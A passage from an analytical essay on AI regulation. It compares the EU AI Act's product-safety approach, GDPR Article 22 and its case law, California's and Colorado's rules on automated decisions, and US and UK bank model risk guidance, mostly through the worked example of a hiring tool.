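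The template did not require such light checks, because the Decision allows public authorities, manufacturers or notified bodies to carry out conformity assessment. The draft had a public body assess certain biometric systems intended for police and border authorities, and chose self-assessment for nearly everything else. Path dependence can explain why the drafters started from these options, but not why they chose the least strict one so often. Lobbying is one possible explanation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that two-thirds of the Commission's expert group on AI represented industry, and that members described industry pressure to drop the term "red lines" from their advice. However, that dispute was about bans, so it is little evidence of who wanted self-assessment.

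### Harms without a safe limit

Engineers can work out what size of gap in a trampoline will trap a child's foot, and a standard can prohibit gaps of that size, but discrimination has no equivalent threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through the Lisbon company's tool, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria. If the tool selects exactly those 80 people, it makes no errors, but it selects 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To select 40 per cent of each, it would have to reject ten men who meet the criteria and accept ten women who do not. The criteria themselves may also be the problem, for example if they penalise a career break. A court would ask whether the employer can justify them for the particular job, which a test before sale cannot settle.

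The provider is also less able than the trampoline maker to judge its own product. The 2008 Decision gives the assessment to the manufacturer because of its "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". But much of the harm from a hiring tool depends on who applies in Ghent and how far recruiters trust the ranking, and the Lisbon company may know little about either.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that providers can hardly detect indirect discrimination without data on traits such as ethnicity, whose use the GDPR restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council have now extended this permission to employers and other deployers, and to AI systems outside the high-risk list. This is a real improvement for conscientious employers, but the extension does not oblige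 anyone it covers to look for bias.

### Who sets the limits and who checks

The legislators set no thresholds, so much of the choice passes to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called them arguably the most important actors in the draft Act, although its text never mentioned them. Consumer groups with little money struggle to follow technical committees, and most groups representing people affected by AI have no experience of standard-setting. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. In a case brought to the European Ombudsman, the complainant had asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on their AI committee, JTC 21.

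Relying on standards also raises a legal problem, because EU case law limits the delegation of rule-making to private bodies. The framework avoids those limits by treating standards as voluntary. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that standards on fundamental rights would strain this arrangement. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over access to toy safety standards, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The ruling left the system in place, but it made it harder to argue that a future standard on bias would be private and voluntary.

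The AI Act rarely requires outside checks before sale. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, only the provider assesses the system. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even there a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose self-assessment, according to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore suspected that notified bodies set up specially for the AI Act might never have any work. They also saw that regulators would lose a source of information, since outside assessors tell them how a law is working in practice. Without outside checks, inspectors have to find faults after sale. The Commission estimated that enforcement would need between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member state level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered dangerously optimistic.

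### The rejected applicant

The 2021 draft gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to a market surveillance authority and no right to sue. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that only those with duties under the Act could challenge a regulator's decision, so a company could contest a recall, but a person affected by its system could not contest the regulator's failure to act. The final Act does let anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. It still creates no right to claim compensation. Unlike the GDPR, it also does not let people go to court when a regulator ignores their complaint, although national law may.

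Under the Omnibus, an equality body that wants to see the hiring tool's file under the Act must now ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the file from the provider or employer if necessary. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws, and the two authorities must help each other. Going through one authority may well be quicker than pursuing a foreign software company, but it makes the equality body depend on a product regulator for its evidence.

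### The case for the template

The strongest argument for product rules may be that rejected applicants are badly placed to enforce the law, because each sees only one refusal and discrimination appears only across hundreds. A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's test records without waiting for a victim to suspect something. A right to complain also does not guarantee action. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wanted such a right in the Act, described data protection enforcement as marked by inaction and paralysis, even though data protection law lets people complain.

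Because the EU is a single market, the Lisbon company can assess its tool once and sell it in 27 countries. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that common rules are defensible for high-risk systems but objected to the draft Act's effect on other systems. The draft's stated aim was to harmonise the rules for all AI systems, but it put most of its duties on a few, so a member state might be unable to regulate a system on which the EU had imposed no duties. Earlier product laws didn't usually harmonise areas in which they set no requirements. The final Act softens this for employment by letting member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

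Self-assessment also scales, whereas a public agency that approved every hiring tool and every major update would need a large staff and would probably develop a backlog. With self-assessment, authorities can concentrate on suspicious cases if they have enough inspectors to find them.

Familiarity is a less convincing argument for applying product safety law to AI. More than a million organisations worldwide hold certificates for the general quality management standard ISO 9001, but only about 36,000 of them are in IT, according to figures Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite. A maker of lifts with AI components will recognise most of the Act's duties, but the Lisbon company may be meeting them for the first time.

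### The standards arrive late

When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, reported that a deadline of August 2025 had slipped to 2026, the year the duties for hiring tools were due to apply.

A European standard normally goes through an Enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment on a draft, and then a Formal Vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) defended letting the delayed AI standards skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry was favourable, with any comments left for the next version. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the Enquiry stayed open to everyone. Even so, a consumer group could raise a sound objection to a clause on bias and the clause could still take effect unchanged. The delay therefore weakened the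 group's main chance to influence the rules.

After the vote on the quality management standard, EN 18286, closed in June 2026, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act, but Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, describes it as a harmonised standard in force from 14 October. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act, and that a standard creates the presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so the Lisbon company won't learn from it how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

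By then the Commission had decided that the timetable could not be met. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that standards or other support were ready, and set a latest possible start date. Parliament and Council preferred certainty and agreed a fixed timeline instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, this timeline delays the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the hiring tool's original deadline.

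Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to let companies have the standards before their duties begin. The European Parliament and Council also cite late standards in the preamble, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Postponing the law because standards are late is awkward for the theory behind the framework, in which standards are voluntary and the legal requirements are clear enough to apply without them. If the requirements had been that clear, missing standards would have been only an inconvenience. However, the lack of national authorities might have justified some delay by itself, so the postponement can't be attributed to the standards alone.

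### What the Omnibus changed

For the hiring tool, the Omnibus changed the date and in some cases the supervisor, but kept every step of the procedure. One clarification treats software more like physical goods. If a company lawfully sells a single unit of a "type and model" before the new deadline, it may keep selling more without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. This is sensible for machinery such as cranes, but a vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could stay outside the rules until it makes a significant change, and someone will have to decide whether retraining the ranking model counts as one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

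The Omnibus makes more substantial changes for manufacturers of physical products, most of which move AI rules further into existing product law. It moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission may grant exemptions from particular AI Act duties where the law covering that product gives equal protection. The Omnibus also confirms that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body.

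The legislators departed furthest from the product safety framework in enforcement. That framework relies on national authorities, but the AI Office now has sole charge of many systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments from a company and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. These powers resemble the Commission's powers in competition cases, so this departure also borrows from an older regime. In law, the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority with these extra powers.

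The new ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent also goes beyond the provider's declared purpose. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that vendors could escape the ban on manipulation by selling a general tool and denying bad intent. The 2026 ban covers such a tool if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators can evidently write a rule that does not depend on intended purpose, although they did so for a specific and very visible harm.

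The preamble to the Omnibus treats the delays as problems of implementation and doesn't discuss another way of regulating high-risk systems. The legislators responded to the late standards by telling the Commission to request more, this time to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. This response is consistent with path dependence, but sensible legislators might also do the same with a law that companies had already spent two years preparing for. The two explanations overlap because the cost of starting again helps keep an early choice in place.

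The EU has also used this template for the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. Both laws have essential requirements and a declaration of conformity, so they are easy to connect. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. If the Lisbon company's tool falls under both laws, the company can deal with security once, but it has no similar option for discrimination.

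## Data protection law and automated decisions

An applicant whom the Lisbon company's tool ranks near the bottom gets most of their rights from data protection law and few from the AI Act. Data protection law regulates the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The employer in Ghent, as controller, must tell applicants what it does with their data. Applicants can see the data, have errors corrected and sometimes object to its use. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the employer must also write a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts.

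None of this depends on the purpose the tool's maker declares, so data protection law avoids one of the main weaknesses of product law. But most of its rules govern how an organisation handles data, and an employer can handle data properly and still make bad decisions. One rule, which is older than EU data protection law, covers the decision itself.

### From a French statute to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also let people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind automated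 results used against them.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule for authorities and companies to the whole Union. It gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The Directive left out the stricter rule for courts, though France has kept it in national law.

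Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018. It covers decisions based "solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It adds explicit consent to the grounds on which such decisions are allowed. When a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

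The word "solely" therefore goes back to 1978, and the drafters of the Directive knew its weakness. In 1992, explaining an amended draft, the Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. A rule about solely automated decisions does not obviously cover that person. This mismatch between the warning and the rule is fairly good evidence of path dependence. The word can also be defended on practical grounds, because without it the rule might cover every bank clerk who consults a spreadsheet.

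### The recruiter who nearly always agrees

Suppose the recruiter in Ghent looks at the tool's recommendation on each applicant and follows it 98 times out of 100. Article 22 may still apply, although read literally it would not, because a person makes the decision. The EU's privacy regulators said in joint guidance in 2018 that token human review does not take a decision outside the article, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

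The agreement rate alone can't show whether this recruiter's review is merely token. If the tool misjudges two applicants in 100, a careful recruiter who catches both mistakes will agree with it 98 times. If it misjudges 20, a recruiter who agrees 98 times has let at least 18 mistakes through. An investigator would need to know how often the tool is wrong, which is difficult in hiring because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The investigator would learn more by planting a few applications with deliberate scoring errors and checking whether the recruiter notices.

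The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected SCHUFA's formula in 2014. SCHUFA also argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan almost every time.

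The Court worried that the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score, because the bank had not calculated it and SCHUFA would owe no explanation if its score did not count as a decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

It is less clear that the judgment helps the applicant in Ghent. SCHUFA calculates scores on its own account and sends them to lenders, whereas an employer that licenses the Lisbon tool and runs it on its own applicants both produces the ranking and makes the decision, so there is no gap between companies. The applicant's lawyer could reply that a ranking influences a recruiter just as much whoever produces it. That seems right as a matter of policy, but the Court relied heavily on the gap in its reasoning.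 The judgment also doesn't define "strongly".

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data to reach the result. The company might, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the outcome, but a formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A rejected job applicant could learn from such an explanation that a two-year career break had lowered their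 rank, but not that the tool ranks most women lower.

### California returns to the older trigger

In 2020 California's voters approved a privacy law that required a new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to write rules on automated decision-making technology. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) applied broadly, including to technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. It would probably have covered the recruiter's tool.

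The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that this means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A hiring tool therefore falls outside the rules if the recruiter using it meets those conditions, even if the recruiter agrees with it 98 times in 100, but it remains covered if the recruiter clicks through without reading. An applicant can hardly tell whether the recruiter reviewed the output, and a business that thinks it falls outside the rules won't send the applicant a notice.

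People the rules do cover get more rights than they would in many places. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists a notice before use, access to information about how the system reached its output, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

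The agency said it narrowed the trigger to simplify implementation "at this time" and to harmonise with privacy laws elsewhere, and that its list of covered decisions was consistent with the GDPR. That is copying other laws rather than path dependence. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes heavy lobbying by business groups, civil society and Governor Gavin Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the final text reflects Newsom's concern about stifling the industry. *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, called the rules "gutted". Lobbying probably explains why the rules became narrower, while existing privacy laws gave the agency an accepted standard for how far to narrow them.

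The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would call their systems AI to claim an exemption. The agency disagreed, and it was surely right, because the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

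### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law also borrowed from Article 22, covering decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". Its central duty, which did not come from Article 22, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to write impact assessments. The law covered systems that were a substantial factor in such a decision, even if a human made the final choice.

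The law never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general then promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, adds that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and that Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

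The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, though older discrimination law still applies. The remaining rules look much more like data protection. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers only technology that processes personal data, a term it defines by reference to the state's privacy act. The employer must notify applicants before using the tool and explain its role within 30 days of rejecting them. Rejected applicants can then correct false data and ask for a human review.

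Colorado's law nevertheless deals better with the recruiter who nearly always agrees with the system's ranking. It covers any ranking that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, whether or not a recruiter is involved. On review, the applicant is entitled to a trained person who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The employer must provide this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, which may prove a large exception. Because the law's scope is so wide, legislators also had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers, databases and much else by name, which supports the practical case for covering only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

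Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before any enforcement action, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The bill gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which the EU's own delays and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws had reinforced. Political pressure explains the repeal better than path dependence does, since the legislature abandoned a newer approach it had already enacted. Path dependence may explain the form of the replacement. Legislators needed a lighter law quickly, and they already had a privacy act with usable definitions and a correction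 procedure.

The detailed rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the attorney general's department took comments on an interim version at a hearing. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply and a narrower presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law's start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to apply from 1 January.

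### From one impact assessment to another

Colorado dropped its impact assessments while the EU was adding one. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no fundamental rights impact assessment, which dismayed civil society groups. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, describes how the European Parliament then proposed requiring one from everyone who deploys a high-risk system. Governments in the Council resisted, and the negotiators limited the requirement mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. It also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

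If a deployer has already met one of the new requirements through its data protection impact assessment, the text only requires the fundamental rights assessment to complement it. The two assessments still differ in important ways.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Any controller, public or private | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services |
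| When | Processing of personal data likely to create a high risk | Before first use of most listed high-risk AI systems |
| Description | The processing and its purposes | The process in which the system will be used, its purpose, and how long and how often |
| Justification | Necessity and proportionality of the processing | Not required |
| Harms | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Specific risks to the people and groups likely to be affected |
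| Measures | Safeguards and security | Human oversight, and steps to take if risks materialise, including complaints |
| Views of those affected | Sought "where appropriate" | Not required |
| Regulator | Consulted first if a high risk would remain | Notified of the results |

The newer assessment covers groups as well as individuals and does not depend on personal data, which is a substantial gain. But it drops the requirement to show that using the system is necessary and proportionate. An authority that wants to score welfare claimants can list the risks, name an overseer, set up a complaints desk and proceed. This underlying assumption that the technology will be used is part of what Kaminski calls "policy baggage". The private employer in Ghent does not have to carry out the newer assessment, though it will almost certainly need the data protection one.

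Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, considers the fundamental rights assessment crucial because the Act has few guiding principles specific to AI and could otherwise become only a law about safety and security. This relies heavily on a form. Gill-Pedro is more hopeful, arguing that the Act sets only a minimum for deployers, so public authorities may ask more searching questions than it requires and may decide against using a system without breaching EU law. The AI Omnibus postponed the duty to carry out the assessment, along with the other high-risk rules.

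### Groups, missing data and the power to say no

Applicants can use a right of access to see only their own files, but regulators can examine all the files together. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for discriminatory use of nationality data in its childcare benefits system. Data protection law could address this harm to a group because the system held data on each parent, but the fine came years after the damage.

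Some automated decisions involve no personal data. A city might use a model to choose which library branches to close, based only on district statistics about age, rents and borrowing. A poor district could lose its library because the model underestimates how many people read in the library without borrowing. The residents would have no personal file to inspect and no decision about an identified individual to contest. They would also have no claim under the California or Colorado rules, which both require personal data.

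Drafters have sometimes proposed limits on whether a system may be built or used at all, but these have tended to be dropped from the final rules. California's 2024 draft prohibited certain processing if its risks to privacy outweighed its benefits. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the final rules retitle that section "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and instead restate a goal from the statute. The European Parliament's version of the fundamental rights assessment barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate its risks, and the final Act omits that too. Mantelero's general explanation is that legislators tolerate some harm from a young technology in return for later benefits and tighten the rules once it matures. Early data protection law is a partial counterexample, because France's 1978 ban on profiling in court judgments was stricter than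 the European rules that followed.

Italy's order against ChatGPT is the best evidence that data protection law can stop a system. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no evident legal basis for collecting their data to train its models, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy almost at once. The GDPR lets an authority ban data processing, and a chatbot can't run without processing its users' data. The Garante could therefore act before any AI statute was in force and without classifying ChatGPT by risk or intended purpose.

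ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had published clearer notices, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training and added an age check. The Garante could shut down a general-purpose chatbot across a whole country, but only on grounds connected with personal data or the protection of children using the service. The changes were real improvements, but they presumably did not affect the quality of ChatGPT's advice on subjects such as Italian leases.

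In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board went further, saying that a regulator could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Such an order would come close to a ban on building the model, but a developer who had obtained the same data lawfully could still build an equally dangerous one.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of when solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision, which would make automated lending easier to defend. The proposal would also confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests when processing personal data to develop AI, subject to safeguards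 and a right to object.

A proposed change to the definition of personal data could matter more. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. The change follows a line of the EU court's case law and would spare some companies duties towards people they can't identify. It would also reduce the amount of data covered by every other right in the regime. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject it.

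Parliament and Council have adopted the AI Omnibus but not the bill containing the GDPR amendments, so Article 22 still has its 2016 wording. The Commission's version of the bill would keep the word "solely" in that article.

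## Bank supervision and the definition of a model

A bank that refuses a loan because of a low credit score also answers to a bank supervisor, whose main concern is whether relying on the score could lose the bank money. American supervisors had guidance on examining credit-scoring models by 1997, and they later applied similar methods to machine learning. These methods depend on whether a tool counts as a "model". If it does, the bank should list it, test it and have someone independent criticise it. From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance defined a model by its numerical output, which fits a credit score but not a program that writes letters.

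### The 2011 guidance and a credit score

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies theories and assumptions, such as those of statistics or finance, to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be someone's judgement, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". In a footnote, the agencies told banks to control more qualitative methods rigorously too, but left those methods outside the guidance.

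Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely credit card applicants are to default within a year. The bank writes down that purpose and enters the model in its inventory, which lists the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. With the inventory, someone can notice if the model is later used to price car loans.

Reviewers then assess the model's conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose each variable, whether the data represent current applicants, and how the model compares with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly. If a small difference in income makes the estimated risk jump, the model may be unstable.

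Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 2,000 customers a 3 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 60 defaults, and if customers default independently, chance will usually keep the number within

60 ± 2 × √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 60 ± 15.

If 95 customers default, the bank should investigate. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have made customers default together, in which case the range above was too narrow.

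Under the 2011 guidance, banks should also monitor how often staff override a model, since a high rate is often a sign that the model needs revision. Privacy regulators, by contrast, see a reviewer's power to override a decision as protection for the applicant.

Finally, the bank needs "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find faults, the incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators should generally not have helped build the model. These steps work well for a credit score because the bank controls the model, the model does one job, and each customer eventually either repays or defaults.

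Bank supervisors' rules on models protect the customer much less than the bank. The examples of model risk in the 2011 guidance are financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. In *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators* (2021), Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, who worked for a fair housing group and a company that tests lending models, proposed counting discriminatory outcomes for consumers as a model risk as well.

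### Reasons for refusing credit

A second requirement on American banks does serve the applicant. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to send rejected applicants a notice, called an adverse action notice, that gives the main reasons for the refusal or says that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't merely write that the applicant scored too low.

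Under the regulation's official commentary, lenders may use a simple method for traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If the applicant got 20 points for payment history against an average of 45, 15 for existing debts against 30, and 25 for length of credit history against 28, the shortfalls are 25, 15 and 3. The lender reports payment history first and debts second.

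A machine-learning model may not assign each factor a fixed number of points to compare. For instance, high debts might matter only for applicants who have recently moved, and two reasonable methods of measuring each factor's contribution can then produce different main reasons for a denial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance agency, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to identify specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 the agency added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason is something else.

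A circular only interprets the law, and new leadership can withdraw it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and remains in force, with no exception for complex models. It also avoids the problem with the word "solely" in European data protection law, because the applicant is entitled to reasons whether a person or a machine refused the loan. In effect, it can stop a lender from using a model that nobody can explain, even if the model predicts defaults very well. But it covers only credit decisions, so it does not help a customer who receives a wrong answer about a fee.

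### A language model that drafts letters

Suppose the same bank pays an AI company for access to a language model that drafts replies to customers. One customer asks whether the bank will waive a late fee because they were in hospital.

It is already unclear whether the drafting tool counts as a model under the 2011 definition. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, so a cautious bank could say that the tool produces quantitative estimates. Another bank could argue that the output is qualitative because the bank uses the letter and never sees the probabilities. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, April 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems.

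The inventory can still work if the bank lists uses instead of models. The same language model might draft letters, summarise complaints and write software, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each use. Its answers about fees also depend on the bank's instructions and the documents it can consult, so an examiner would learn little from an entry with only the supplier's name and a version number.

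Reviewers have much less to examine when they assess conceptual soundness. There is no list of chosen variables to defend, and no accepted theory explains why the model's training should make it right about hospital stays and late fees. The supplier may also keep the training data secret. Even the test of small changes is difficult to interpret, because adding the word "not" to a question should probably change the answer completely, while rewording the whole question without changing its meaning should leave the answer the same.

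Outcomes analysis has no outcome to use here, because no later event shows whether a letter was right, so employees have to compare it with the bank's actual terms. If they check 500 letters and find mistakes in ten, the true error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, or 1,000 to 4,000 wrong letters a month for a bank that sends 100,000. This error rate also counts a wrong branch address the same as a false demand for money. Sampling is still worth doing, but it is more like a call centre's checks on its staff than like comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

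Effective challenge fails because the bank's validators have little influence over the AI company. The 2011 guidance applies validation to purchased models as well as those a bank builds. Validators can change the instructions, restrict the tool or refuse to let the bank use it, but they can't make the company retrain the model. The company may also update the model, in which case last month's sample comes from a version the bank no longer uses.

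### What the regulators asked banks

American regulators asked about AI before language models became common in banks. On 29 March 2021, five agencies announced their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, according to regreport.info's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the CFPB, the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions.

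In the request, the agencies described AI's difficulties largely as obstacles to the existing steps for checking a model. It is harder for managers to judge the conceptual soundness of a model that nobody can explain, and harder to validate one that updates itself. The agencies also mentioned discrimination, deception and privacy, so their concerns went beyond the bank's own losses.

Several of the 17 questions presupposed that the bank using a model would validate it. The agencies asked how banks use after-the-fact explanations to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, how they manage models that update themselves, and whether model risk management helps or hinders checks for discrimination in lending. They also asked what difficulties banks face with AI from outside suppliers and how banks manage the risks, but not whether the agencies themselves should examine the suppliers. Other questions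 covered how lenders can identify reasons for refusing credit when they use AI, and whether Regulation B was clear enough.

*Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, described dealers' concern that the questions would lead to stricter rules, which could stifle innovation in modelling. The request for information shows whose work officials expected to regulate, but it is weak evidence of what they had ruled out, because its purpose was to find out what firms do.

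In Britain, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority published a discussion paper on AI, DP5/22, in October 2022. They asked whether existing rules were sufficient and whether financial regulators should define AI. They also discussed dangers to the whole financial system, such as many firms using similar data and algorithms. Their feedback statement, FS2/23, summarised 54 replies in October 2023 and proposed no policy. Most respondents thought a regulatory definition of AI would not help. They considered the PRA's proposed principles on model risk broadly sufficient, though in need of some clarification, and wanted more guidance on models and data from outside suppliers.

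The PRA had published its final principles in May 2023 as SS1/23, initially for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Much of its definition of a model matches the American one, but it includes qualitative outputs, so the letter-drafting tool could fall within it. British regulators started from a very similar method and widened its scope, so nobody had to leave text out because of the old American definition. Even with the wider definition, though, British validators still have no outcome to test the letters against.

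### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions such as making a payment). It also changes the treatment of ordinary models.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
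|---|---|---|
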